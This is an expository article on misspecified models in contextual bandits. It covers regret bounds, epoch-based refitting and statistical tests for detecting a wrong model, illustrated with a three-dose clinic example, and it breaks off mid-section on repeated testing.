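# When a Learner Should Abandon Its Model: Misspecification Tests, Epoch-Based Switching and Their Effect on Guarantees

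## What does it mean for a learner's model to be wrong?

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data. Almost every model is misspecified in this strict sense, which is often acceptable when the goal is only to describe data. Misspecification is a bigger problem for a learner that acts on its model, because the model then influences which data the learner sees next. Learning theorists study this problem mostly in a setting called the contextual bandit.

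### The setting

In each of the $T$ rounds of a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context $x$, picks one of $K$ actions and observes the reward of that action only. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses the running example of a doctor, in which the context is a patient's history and vital signs, the action is a treatment, and the reward is how the patient does. The doctor never learns how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

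A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, that maps each context to an action. Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the true mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$. The best policy $\pi^*$ picks the action with the highest $f^*$ in every context, and regret is the reward the learner loses by comparison with it:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f^*(x_t,\pi^*(x_t))-f^*(x_t,a_t)\big].$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round goes to zero. A learner that keeps incurring the same positive regret every round has failed to learn.

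Because the learner sees only the rewards of the actions it takes, it has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying actions to learn about them) and exploitation (taking the action that looks best so far). Foster and Rakhlin give a small example of what can happen without exploration. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. A learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on its single trial, and the learner never tries it again, losing 0.25 a round on average. This failure comes from having too little data on one action, not from a wrong model.

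Contexts rarely repeat exactly, so a learner needs a way to apply what it learned from one patient to the next. It uses a reward model $\hat f$, a fitted function that predicts the mean reward of each action in each context. The learner chooses $\hat f$ from a model class $\mathcal F$, usually by least squares, and $d$ denotes the dimension or complexity of that class. Every reward model induces a policy that takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The class is well-specified, or "realizable" in much of the literature, if it contains $f^*$. This is still the usual starting assumption. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) assumes it for the main results and treats misspecification as a variant.

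A learner with a reward model can explore in proportion to how little it expects to lose. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, use a rule of this kind in an algorithm called FALCON. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest prediction, the learner takes each other action $a$ with probability

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,\big(\hat f(x,\hat a)-\hat f(x,a)\big)}$$

and gives the rest of the probability to $\hat a$. A small $\gamma$ spreads the choices out and a large one concentrates them on $\hat a$. FALCON raises $\gamma$ as data accumulate, so the learner explores a lot early and little later.

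FALCON also works in epochs, blocks of rounds in which the learner keeps its model fixed, and refits only at the end of each one. One reason is that this saves computation. If epoch $m$ ends at round $2^m$, each epoch is about as long as all the earlier ones combined, and a million rounds need only about 20 fits. Simchi-Levi and Xu prove that, with a well-specified class, refitting this rarely still gives essentially the best possible growth rate of regret. The other reason is that while the policy stays fixed and contexts come from one distribution, the observations in an epoch are independent draws, as the standard guarantees for regression require. But the twentieth epoch lasts 524,288 rounds, and a learner that starts it with a bad model keeps that model throughout unless something interrupts the epoch.

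### Three doses and a straight line

Suppose a clinic can give a drug at dose 1, 2 or 3, and the true probabilities that a patient benefits are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, respectively. These probabilities are the same for all patients, so the context plays no part for now. The learner's model class is the set of straight lines in the dose, which has $d=2$ parameters (an intercept and a slope).

If each dose is given to the same large number of patients, the least-squares line predicts about 0.38, 0.43 and 0.48 for doses 1, 2 and 3. The learner therefore picks dose 3 and loses $0.8-0.3=0.5$ a round.

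If the learner now gives only dose 3, its prediction for that dose soon becomes accurate. Many lines pass through 0.3 at dose 3, and one of them also passes through 0.2 at dose 1, so it fits any old records the clinic has of dose 1. That line predicts 0.25 for dose 2. Only results from patients on dose 2 could contradict it, and the learner gets none while it keeps giving dose 3.

A trickle of exploration does not rescue the learner either, as long as it insists on a line. Any straight line places dose 2 exactly halfway between its neighbours, so no sloping line ranks dose 2 first. Suppose the learner gives its favourite dose to 98% of patients and each of the others to 1%, and refits at the end of every epoch on that epoch's data. With epochs long enough for noise to average out, the fits are these:

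| Data behind the fit | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean benefit | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | |
| Equal numbers on each dose | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.48 | dose 3 |
| 98% on dose 3 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | dose 1 |
| 98% on dose 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.52 | dose 3 |

The learner moves back and forth between the two bad doses indefinitely. Each fit is accurate at the dose that supplied most of the data and very inaccurate at other doses.

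Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) saw this happen in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, where they simulated a variant of FALCON with a linear model on a problem with two actions. The context is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The first action has an average reward of 1 when the context exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while the second has a reward of 0.5 throughout. In individual runs, regret per epoch jumped between very low and very high values, and the average over 50 runs fell at first and then began to rise.

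This case is more troubling than the three doses because a good line exists. The same three researchers had introduced the problem a year earlier in *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020), which points out that the best linear approximation induces exactly the optimal policy. Their learner used LinUCB, an algorithm that takes the action with the highest plausible reward under a linear model. After a few hundred observations it had more or less found the good line, but then it drifted away. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where all the data come from the optimal policy. That policy takes the first action only when the context exceeds 0.5, so the data don't show how the action performs at lower contexts, and every recorded mean for it is 1. A line fitted to those records is flat at 1, so the learner would take the first action in every context.

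The two examples also show that regret depends on the benchmark. Some algorithms compete only with the best policy in a set that the analyst fixes in advance. If that set holds only the policies that sloping lines induce, dose 3 is the best the clinic can do and the learner has no regret, although it loses 0.5 a round against $\pi^*$. For deciding whether to abandon a model, $\pi^*$ is the relevant benchmark, because a learner compared only with policies its own class can express would never have a reason to leave that class.

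### How wrong is the model?

Misspecification error is the distance from the truth to the best function in the class. The stricter version takes the worst case over all contexts and actions:

$$\varepsilon=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sup_{x,a}\ |f(x,a)-f^*(x,a)|.$$

For the three doses, the line that keeps its largest error as small as possible predicts 0.475, 0.525 and 0.575. It misses every dose by 0.275, so $\varepsilon=0.275$. (It too favours dose 3.)

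A worst case over contexts can be harsh, because one unusual kind of patient is enough to make $\varepsilon$ large. The alternative is a root mean square, but its weights come from the learner's policy. The best line has a root mean square error of about 0.26 under equal allocation, about 0.05 under the 98% policy, and zero under a policy that gives only dose 3. A measure based only on the learner's current behaviour would therefore make the model appear to improve as the learner stops giving dose 2.

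Krishnamurthy and colleagues deal with this in the 2021 paper by taking the worst case over the policies that the learner might use:

$$B=\max_{p\in\mathcal K(\mathcal F)} b(p),\qquad\text{where}\quad b(p)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{p}\big[(f-f^*)^2\big].$$

The average $\mathbb E_p$ is over contexts and the actions that policy $p$ picks in them, so $b(p)$ is the mean squared error of the best function in the class on data from $p$. The set $\mathcal K(\mathcal F)$ contains the policies whose action probabilities depend on the context only through the predictions of some model in $\mathcal F$. It includes FALCON's exploration rule and the policy that always takes the action with the highest prediction. The order of the two operations matters. The policy is chosen first, to make $b(p)$ as large as possible, and the function is then chosen to minimize the error on data from that policy.

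For the three doses, the worst policy gives dose 2 to half the patients and each of the others to a quarter. The best line then has a mean squared error of about 0.076, so $\sqrt B=0.275$, the same as $\varepsilon$. The two agree because there is only one context to average over. Suppose that only one patient in a hundred responds this way and a line is exactly right for everyone else. Suppose also that the learner can tell the two kinds of patient apart and fits a separate line to each. Then $\varepsilon$ is still 0.275, but $B$ falls by a factor of a hundred and $\sqrt B$ is 0.0275. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) uses another average, which takes the worst action in each round but averages over the contexts that actually arrive, and it too never exceeds $\varepsilon$.

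The learner knows none of these numbers. Foster and colleagues remark that estimating either the worst-case error or their average error seems impossible without knowing the true mean function. In the clinic, the learner would need to know the true benefit of dose 2 to work out how far the line is from the truth, and if it knew that benefit, it would hardly need the line.

### Bias and variance

A fitted model can be far from the truth for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Bias is the error of the best function in the class. Variance is the extra error that comes from having fitted on limited data. For a regression on $n$ independent observations from a policy $p$, the usual guarantee has the form

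$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]\ \le\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]+\xi(n),$$

with high probability, where both expectations are over contexts and over actions from $p$. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which is at most $B$ for any policy in $\mathcal K(\mathcal F)$. The second is the estimation rate $\xi(n)$. For a well-specified class with finitely many functions, Foster and Rakhlin give a rate of order $\log|\mathcal F|/n$. It shrinks as data accumulate and is larger for richer classes. Nothing the learner does with more data from the same policy changes the first term.

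In the clinic, with 30 patients split equally among the doses, the line has a squared bias of 0.067 and a variance of about 0.012. With 3,000 patients, the variance falls to 0.0001 but the squared bias is still 0.067. A learner that estimated each dose separately, with three free numbers instead of two, would have a variance of about 0.018 at 30 patients and no bias.

A slightly wrong model can be a better choice than a richer class. If the true benefit of dose 2 were 0.27 instead of 0.8, a straight line would still be wrong, but $\varepsilon$ would be only 0.01 and the best line would correctly rank dose 3 highest. The squared bias would be below 0.0001. Under equal allocation, the line would have smaller expected squared error than the dose-by-dose averages for roughly the first 2,000 patients, because it has one fewer number to estimate. This saving is small with three doses, but with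 thousands of possible features it can determine whether the learner makes any progress.

The split also explains why misspecification tends to cause trouble late. FALCON and its relatives set $\gamma$ from the estimation rate, which falls with $n$ whether or not the class contains the true model. The learner therefore explores less as $n$ grows, based on a quantity that excludes bias.

### What the learner can do about it

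The mildest response to a wrong model is to refit within the same class, which every epoch-based learner already does. Refitting reduces variance, but it can't solve the clinic's problem because another line still won't rank dose 2 highest.

Moving to a richer model class can correct the error. A parabola, which has one more parameter than a line, passes through all three true means. But if the learner's records cover only dose 3, a parabola fits them no better than a line did, and the learner would have to explore again before the new class could help.

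A learner can instead stop modelling, at least for a while, and use a fixed policy. Even a simple fallback can do better than a wrong model. Picking a dose at random earns 0.43 a round on average, compared with 0.30 for the dose the line predicts is best. In the 2021 algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the learner returns to the earlier policy whose record guarantees the highest reward and stays with it permanently, which limits the damage but also ends the learning.

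The last option is to restart, which means throwing away the old data and beginning again, perhaps with the same class. This makes sense if the world has changed and the old data no longer describe it. If the benefits have been 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 all along, a restarted learner with the same class will most likely repeat its mistake.

Choosing among these requires some evidence that the model is at fault. A misspecification test compares observations with what they should look like if the model were adequate, and rejects the model when the gap is too large. A false rejection occurs when the test rejects an adequate model, such as the line in the clinic where dose 2 has a benefit of 0.27. That line is false, but it is off by at most 0.01 and recommends the right dose, so a learner that drops it takes on extra variance or a frozen policy and gains little or nothing. A missed misspecification occurs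 when the test passes a model that is harmfully wrong. In the original clinic, a learner that gives only dose 3 will make this error however carefully it checks its forecasts for that dose. Even when a test catches the problem, there is a detection delay, which is the number of rounds between the model's becoming harmful and its rejection. At 0.5 units of benefit per round, the clinic loses 500 units over a delay of a thousand patients.

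## How much does a wrong model cost a learner who keeps it?

A learner that picks a model class and never tests or leaves it still has a bound on its regret, usually with two terms. The learning term covers the regret it would have even if the class were well-specified. The misspecification term is proportional to the misspecification error and to the number of rounds.

### The two terms

In a linear bandit, each action comes with $d$ known features, and the model predicts the action's mean reward as a weighted sum of them. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, analyse an algorithm for the case where the same actions are available in every round. In each epoch it tries a few well-chosen actions, fits the weights by least squares, and drops every action whose predicted reward is too far below the highest prediction. Leaving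 out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{dT}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T.$$

When both terms are divided by $T$, the learning term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, but the misspecification term stays at $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round. The same two-part form appears in newer settings, such as the one in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), where each context depends on the one before.

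Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, prove a bound for any model class, with $K$ actions and arbitrary contexts. Their algorithm, SquareCB, chooses actions by the same kind of rule as FALCON. Again without constants, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{KT\cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}+\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T,$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is the regression's total squared error over $T$ rounds, minus that of the best function in the class. For linear models this is about $d$, up to a logarithm. A richer class raises only the learning term.

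The $\sqrt K$ comes from the price of exploration. Under the rule, an action that looks worse by some gap gets a probability of at most $1/(\gamma\cdot\text{gap})$, so exploring it costs at most $1/\gamma$ a round in predicted reward, and exploring all of them costs at most $K/\gamma$. Errors in the predictions themselves cost about $\gamma$ times the squared error, which misspecification keeps at up to $\varepsilon^2$. The two costs balance at $\gamma=\sqrt K/\varepsilon$, where each is $\varepsilon\sqrt K$. A learner that knows $\varepsilon$ should therefore stop raising $\gamma$ at about that level and go on exploring indefinitely. (When $B$ measures the error instead, the corresponding price is $\sqrt{KB}$ a round, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a lower bound of that order.)

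### Where the $\sqrt d$ comes from

A learner whose model has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ can lose more than a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ in reward each round, because it uses a function fitted to some of the actions rather than the best function in the class. That fit can magnify the error on the other actions.

In the clinic example, to estimate a straight line as precisely as possible from noisy data, the learner should give half the patients dose 1 and the other half dose 3, because the two ends determine a line best. This design gives the learner no data on dose 2, where the fitted line is wrong. The line predicts 0.25 for that dose, which is 0.55 too low, or twice the $\varepsilon$ of 0.275.

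A least-squares prediction is a weighted combination of the observed rewards, each of which may differ from the best linear fit by up to $\varepsilon$. Lattimore and colleagues use a classical theorem on experimental design to show that, for any set of features, the learner can choose which actions to try so that these errors shift the prediction by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

Work showing that even a cleverer learner cannot avoid the factor altogether began in reinforcement learning, where a learner makes a sequence of $H$ decisions before it sees how well it did. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) construct problems in which linear functions of $d$ features predict the value of every policy to within about $\sqrt{H/d}$. But the learner still needs a number of trials exponential in $H$ to find a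 good policy, even if it knows exactly how its actions change the state. They suggest that the difficulty is a distribution mismatch, because the learner doesn't know which data its predictions need to be accurate on.

Lattimore and colleagues turn this construction into a one-step problem. In $d$ dimensions there is room for a number of unit vectors exponential in $d$, every two of them nearly perpendicular. Give each action one of these vectors as its features, and suppose that a single action has a reward of $\delta$ while all the others have zero. A linear function that points along the good action's features predicts $\delta$ for it and at most $\varepsilon$ for any other action, so the linear class has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. But this would be equally true if any other action were the good one, so the features give no clue to where it is. The learner has to try about half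 the actions to find it, and loses $\delta$ a round until it does. The resulting lower bound is

$$R_T\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,\min\!\Big(T,\tfrac{K-1}{2}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\log K}}.$$

With 1,000 features and no noise, finding an action within $2\varepsilon$ of the best can take more than $10^{13}$ trials, but finding one within about $91\varepsilon$ takes fewer than 8,000, however many actions there are. In general, with $d$ features, a learner that accepts a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ needs only slightly more than $d$ trials, while one that requires a loss close to $\varepsilon$ may have to try nearly every action.

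No such factor appears in ordinary prediction, where the learner doesn't choose its data and the model is judged by its average error on new data from the same source. The squared error is then about $d/n+\varepsilon^2$. A bandit learner, by contrast, picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which is often one whose reward the model overestimates.

For small $d$, the lower bound is much weaker than the upper bound. With 25 features and 1,000 actions, the lower bound is about $0.66\varepsilon$ a round, compared with $5\varepsilon$ for the upper bound, and it holds only for about the first 500 rounds. When there are fewer actions than features ($K<d$), Foster and Rakhlin's $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ bound also improves on $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

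### How long is a slightly wrong model worth keeping?

The learning term and the misspecification term of the linear bound are equal when

$$\sqrt{dT}=\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad T=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At first, the learner loses more from what it has not yet learned than from its wrong model. The round at which this reverses does not depend on the dimension, and halving the model's error makes it come four times as late.

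Suppose $d=25$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and there are $K=400$ actions. For comparison, a learner with no model treats every action separately and has regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$.

| Round $T$ | Learning term $\sqrt{dT}$ | Misspecification term $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ | Sum | No model, $\sqrt{KT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 22,500 | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
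| 90,000 | 1,500 | 9,000 | 10,500 | 6,000 |

At round 10,000 the misspecification term is already twice the learning term, but the wrong model still has a lower total bound than the alternative. The totals become equal only at round 22,500, nine times the round at which the misspecification term overtakes the learning term. So a simple, slightly wrong model can be worth keeping for a long time, even if the learner knows it's wrong. These are upper bounds without their constants, so the specific rounds shouldn't be taken literally.

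In the bound for general regression, the terms are equal when $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)/T=\varepsilon^2$. The left side corresponds to the estimation rate $\xi(T)$, so the misspecification term becomes the larger one when squared bias exceeds variance. For a linear model this happens at about $T=d/\varepsilon^2$, or roughly 62,500 with the same numbers. Here the dimension does matter, because only the learning term contains $d$.

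A learner can't calculate any of these dates in advance if $\varepsilon$ is unknown. The elimination algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues achieves its bound without being given $\varepsilon$, and having it would remove only a logarithmic factor. But if the aim is instead to certify which actions are nearly optimal, a model with an unknown amount of error is no more useful than having no model, according to *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025).

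Not every algorithm satisfies the two-term bound. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB can violate it badly when the available actions change. Their example has two features with true weights of 0.5 and −0.5. For the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action at a time, with features $(\varepsilon,0)$ and $(0,\varepsilon)$ in turn. A linear model would give these actions rewards of $\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$, but a misspecification of size $\varepsilon$ is enough to swap the signs. LinUCB therefore learns weights close to −0.5 and 0.5. In the second half, it can choose between an action with features $(2,1)$ and a reward of 0.5, and an action with a reward of zero. It predicts about −0.5 for the better action and takes the other one every time. The loss of 0.5 a round doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$, although a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a longer first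 half to mislead the learner.

Adding a bonus to each action's score to allow for misspecification repairs LinUCB, but the learner has to know $\varepsilon$ to calculate the bonus.

### When a wrong model does no lasting harm

All the bounds so far concern the worst case. A learner that keeps a wrong model loses nothing in the long run if the model's errors are too small to change which action looks best. How small they must be depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the best action and the second best.

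A fit can magnify the error to about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the model should be harmless when $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is well below $\Delta$. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* that if $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold of about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, their algorithm has regret of order $d^2/\Delta$ with high probability, which doesn't grow with $T$.

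The algorithm is a version of LinUCB that discards some observations. With $n$ observations in the fit, misspecification can add $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ to the width of the confidence interval, measured relative to the noise, so a learner that uses every observation becomes less sure of its model as $n$ grows. The modified learner adds an observation only if its estimate for the chosen action was still quite uncertain. It soon stops adding data, and from then on its remaining error is too small to make it choose a worse action.

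Zhang and colleagues adapt the argument with nearly perpendicular features to show that, above the threshold, there are problems on which any learner loses $\Delta$ a round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions. A learner with time to try every action can learn, but the features no longer give it any advantage over having no model.

In a simulation with 16 features, 100 actions, an error of 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18, which puts the threshold at 0.045, ordinary LinUCB had an average regret of 405 over 10,000 rounds. The version that discards data had 236, with none in the last 1,000 rounds. That result depended on a sensible cutoff for discarding data. When the cutoff was too high, average regret rose to about 1,790. An older algorithm, SupLinUCB, has a guarantee of the same order and doesn't require knowing the gap, but its regret reached 748 before it too stopped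 making mistakes.

The simulation is more encouraging than the theorem behind it, which, with its constants included, covers this problem only if the error is below roughly 0.00007. The clinic example shows the risk of using the threshold $\Delta/\sqrt d$ without those constants. There $\Delta=0.5$ and $d=2$, so the threshold is 0.35. The line's error of 0.275 is below that, but no line ranks dose 2 first.

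Errors can also be harmless when they fall mainly on bad actions. *No-Regret Linear Bandits Beyond Realizability* lets the error at each action grow in proportion to how much worse that action is than the best one. LinUCB then works without modification, even if the model is very wrong about bad actions, as long as it is accurate about those close to the best. The clinic doesn't meet this condition, because a line through 0.8 at dose 2 has to be at least 0.8 at dose 1 or at dose 3.

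Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, go further and put no limit on the size of the error. One of their examples has two actions with true rewards of 20 and 18, and a model with a single weight $\theta$ that predicts $3\theta$ for the first action and $\theta$ for the second. The smallest possible error is 8.5, over four times the gap of 2. Yet every least-squares fit has a positive $\theta$, whatever mixture of the two actions supplied the data, so the learner always prefers the first action and is always right. (If the rewards were 18 and 20, the same model would make it wrong in every round. The learner does well here because the model's built-in preference happens to be correct.)

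The general condition is that the least-squares fit must rank the truly best action first, however the data are allocated among the actions. It's enough to check this for the models that fit some $d$ of the actions exactly, because every weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact fits, and if two linear models both rank an action first, so does any average of them.

When the condition holds with some margin for noise, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that LinUCB has regret of order $d\sqrt T$. They also prove a bound of order $\sqrt T$ for the ε-greedy algorithm, which usually takes the action with the highest prediction but picks one at random with probability $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$. The ε in its name is this probability, not the level of misspecification. Once the noise has averaged out, only the random picks add regret, and there are about $2\sqrt T$ of them in $T$ rounds. With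 contexts, the condition requires the best action to rank first in every context, again under every allocation of data. A single good line isn't enough, which is why LinUCB could drift away from one in the example of Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

In the clinic $d=2$, so there are three exact fits to check, one for each pair of doses. The line through doses 1 and 2 predicts 1.4 for dose 3 and ranks it first. The line through doses 2 and 3 predicts 1.3 for dose 1 and ranks that first. The line through doses 1 and 3 favours dose 3. The condition requires dose 2 every time, and it never gets it. Two other clinics show how much depends on the shape of the truth:

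| True benefit of doses 1, 2, 3 | Error $\varepsilon$ | Gap $\Delta$ | $\Delta/\sqrt d$ | Best dose | Ranked first by the three exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2 | 3, 1, 3 |
| 0.20, 0.27, 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

In the last clinic the error is five times $\Delta/\sqrt d$, but the line is harmless. For three equally spaced doses, the condition is that the benefit keeps rising or keeps falling with the dose. A doctor might have good reason to believe that without knowing how curved the relationship is.

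The condition is hard to check in larger problems. With 400 actions and 25 features, there are more than $10^{39}$ sets of 25 actions, and the exact fits depend on true mean rewards that the learner doesn't know. The learner also can't assume that small departures from a linear model are safe. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows that, in the worst case, a single action that deviates from the model can make LinUCB's regret grow linearly.

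A learner can model less from the start. To choose an action, it needs only the differences between the actions' rewards, so an error that shifts every reward estimate equally in a given context does no harm. Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2022), in *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, build a bandit algorithm that estimates these differences, known as treatment effects, instead of the rewards. They report that it needs less data and tolerates misspecification better.

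Suppose patients' recovery depends on their age in a complicated way, and one drug adds 0.1 to the chance of recovery at every age. A model of rewards is misspecified unless it gets the effect of age right, but a model of the treatment effect only has to get one number right. Modeling only the treatment effect wouldn't help the original clinic, because its straight-line model is wrong about the differences between doses. Going from dose 1 to dose 2 adds 0.6 and going from dose 2 to dose 3 subtracts 0.5, but on a straight line the two steps are always equal.

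## How can a learner test its model on data it gathered itself?

A misspecification test computes a statistic that measures the gap between the model and the observations, and rejects the model if the statistic exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the analyst first chooses an error budget, the highest acceptable probability of a false rejection.

A straight line puts the benefit of dose 2 halfway between those of doses 1 and 3. The learner can therefore test for a line by taking the average benefit recorded at dose 2 and subtracting the midpoint of the averages for doses 1 and 3. If a line is right, this difference is zero apart from noise. In the original clinic it is $0.8-0.25=0.55$. With ten patients on each dose, its standard error is about 0.16 and an error budget of 5% gives a rejection threshold of about 0.31, so the test will usually reject the line.

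### Classical specification tests

*Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis* (Ramsey, 1969) showed that several kinds of specification error give a regression's residuals non-zero means. Ramsey's RESET test refits the regression with powers of the fitted values as extra predictors, and rejects the model if they improve the fit by more than chance would explain. In the clinic, the fitted values lie on a sloping line and their squares lie on a parabola, so RESET compares the fit of a curve with that of a line.

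Hausman (1976), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, compares two estimates of the same quantity. One has the smallest possible variance if the model is right, but is biased if the model is wrong. The other is noisier but unbiased in both cases. Hausman proves that if the model is right, the variance of their difference is the larger variance minus the smaller. For dose 2, the two estimates are the line's prediction and the plain average of the patients who got that dose. With $n$ patients on each dose and noise variance $\sigma^2$, their variances are $\sigma^2/(3n)$ and $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference has variance $2\sigma^2/(3n)$. At 100 patients per dose, the estimates are about 0.43 and 0.80, more than ten standard errors apart. Hausman also warns that a small difference is reassuring only if its standard error is small too. Otherwise the test lacks power and would probably have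 missed a real error.

*Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021) describes White's information matrix test, which compares two measures of how much information the data contain about the parameters. One is based on the curvature of the log-likelihood and the other on the variance of its slope, and they agree if the model is right. Because the test checks the whole distribution of the data, it can reject a model that predicts every mean correctly but has the wrong noise distribution, which doesn't help a learner that only needs mean rewards.

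### The noise floor

The most obvious statistic is the mean squared error of the model's predictions on new data, but this includes noise that no model could predict:

$$\mathbb E\big[(r-\hat f)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(r-f^*)^2\big].$$

Krishnamurthy, Propp and Athey (2024) point out in *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* that the learner can estimate the left side but doesn't know how much of it comes from each of the two terms on the right.

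In the clinic, each patient either benefits or doesn't, which counts as 1 or 0. With equal numbers on each dose, the best-fitting line has a mean squared error of 0.244, with 0.067 from bias and 0.177 from noise. In a hypothetical second clinic where the true benefits are 0.38, 0.43 and 0.48, the same line is correct, yet its mean squared error is also 0.244, all of it from noise. With yes-or-no outcomes, the expected squared error of the best-fitting line depends only on the line itself, so no threshold on that error could separate the two clinics.

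One solution is to compare the model with a richer one on the same data, because the noise is in both errors and cancels. The earlier version of that paper, *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021), splits an epoch's data into a training part and a holdout part. It fits both the class under test, $i$, and the richest available class, $M$, on the training part, and rejects class $i$ if

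$$\hat L(\hat g_i)>\hat L(\hat g_M)+4\,\xi_i+\frac{26}{3}\cdot\frac{\log(6/\zeta)}{n_{\text{ho}}}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the mean squared error on the $n_{\text{ho}}$ holdout observations, $\xi_i$ is the estimation rate of class $i$ on the training part, and $\zeta$ is the error budget. The two added terms allow for the limited size of the training and holdout parts. If the richest class in the clinic example estimates each dose separately, the difference in error settles at 0.067. With $\zeta=0.05$, the last term alone exceeds this difference until the holdout part has about 620 patients, whereas the halfway statistic needed about 30 patients in total. Constants from proofs are often this conservative. The comparison also assumes that the richest class contains the truth, since two classes that are wrong in the same way will look equally good.

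Another solution is to average the signed errors instead of squaring them, because noise then averages out to zero. The halfway statistic does this, as does the test in the 2024 version, which compares the model's estimate of a policy's value with an estimate based on observed rewards. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the learner can check only a limited set of policies this way, because each comparison adds another chance of a false rejection.

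### Data from a lopsided policy

If the learner divides patients equally among the doses, it needs about 63 of them for the halfway statistic in the original clinic to reach five standard errors. If it gives dose 3 to 98% of patients and each of the other doses to 1%, it needs about 1,660. Only about 17 of those patients receive each of the other doses, and the patients on these rare doses account for nearly all of the statistic's noise.

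To detect an error of a given size, the learner needs a certain number of observations where the error occurs. Halving the exploration rate doubles the time it takes to collect them, and so doubles the detection delay. Under FALCON's exploration rule, the number of observations on an action that looks worse by a fixed gap grows only as the square root of the epoch's length, so an epoch a hundred times as long provides about ten times as many.

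If the learner doesn't explore, no amount of data is enough to test its model. The 2021 version of the model-selection paper assumes "clear misspecification", which means that a wrong class has at least some minimum average squared error whatever policy the learner follows. The clinic violates this assumption when the learner gives only dose 3.

The records a learner has can also mislead it. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) explains that bandit algorithms produce biased averages and unstable variances. An action that does badly at first gets few further trials, so its low average persists, while an action that is lucky at first gets more trials, which correct its average.

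The learner can remove this bias because it knows the probability $p$ with which it chose each action. If it divides each result by that probability, a result on a dose with a 1% chance counts 100 times, which makes up for the 99 patients who got something else. But the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to $1/p$, so the learner still needs to explore.

These variances change as the policy changes. *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (2025) handles this by scaling each term with a variance estimated only from earlier rounds. In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025), a wrong reward model can also prevent a standard algorithm's policy from settling, and estimates based on its data then no longer follow the usual bell curve. A clinic that alternates between doses 1 and 3 has this problem, so a threshold that assumes a bell curve may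 be badly wrong there, even if the analyst accepts a slightly wrong model. An epoch-based learner avoids part of the problem by testing each epoch's data separately, because the policy is fixed within an epoch.

A learner could also explore to improve the test. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) presents tests that remain valid under almost any order of sampling, and bandit strategies that choose actions to maximize the test statistic. These strategies give the test more power for the same number of observations, but the actions they choose may earn little reward.

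### How often can the learner look?

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true model if the learner runs it once. If the learner reruns it every round on all the data so far, it will eventually reject a true model with probability one, because the test statistic keeps fluctuating and, given unlimited time, will exceed any fixed number of standard errors. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this back to the 1940s and cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

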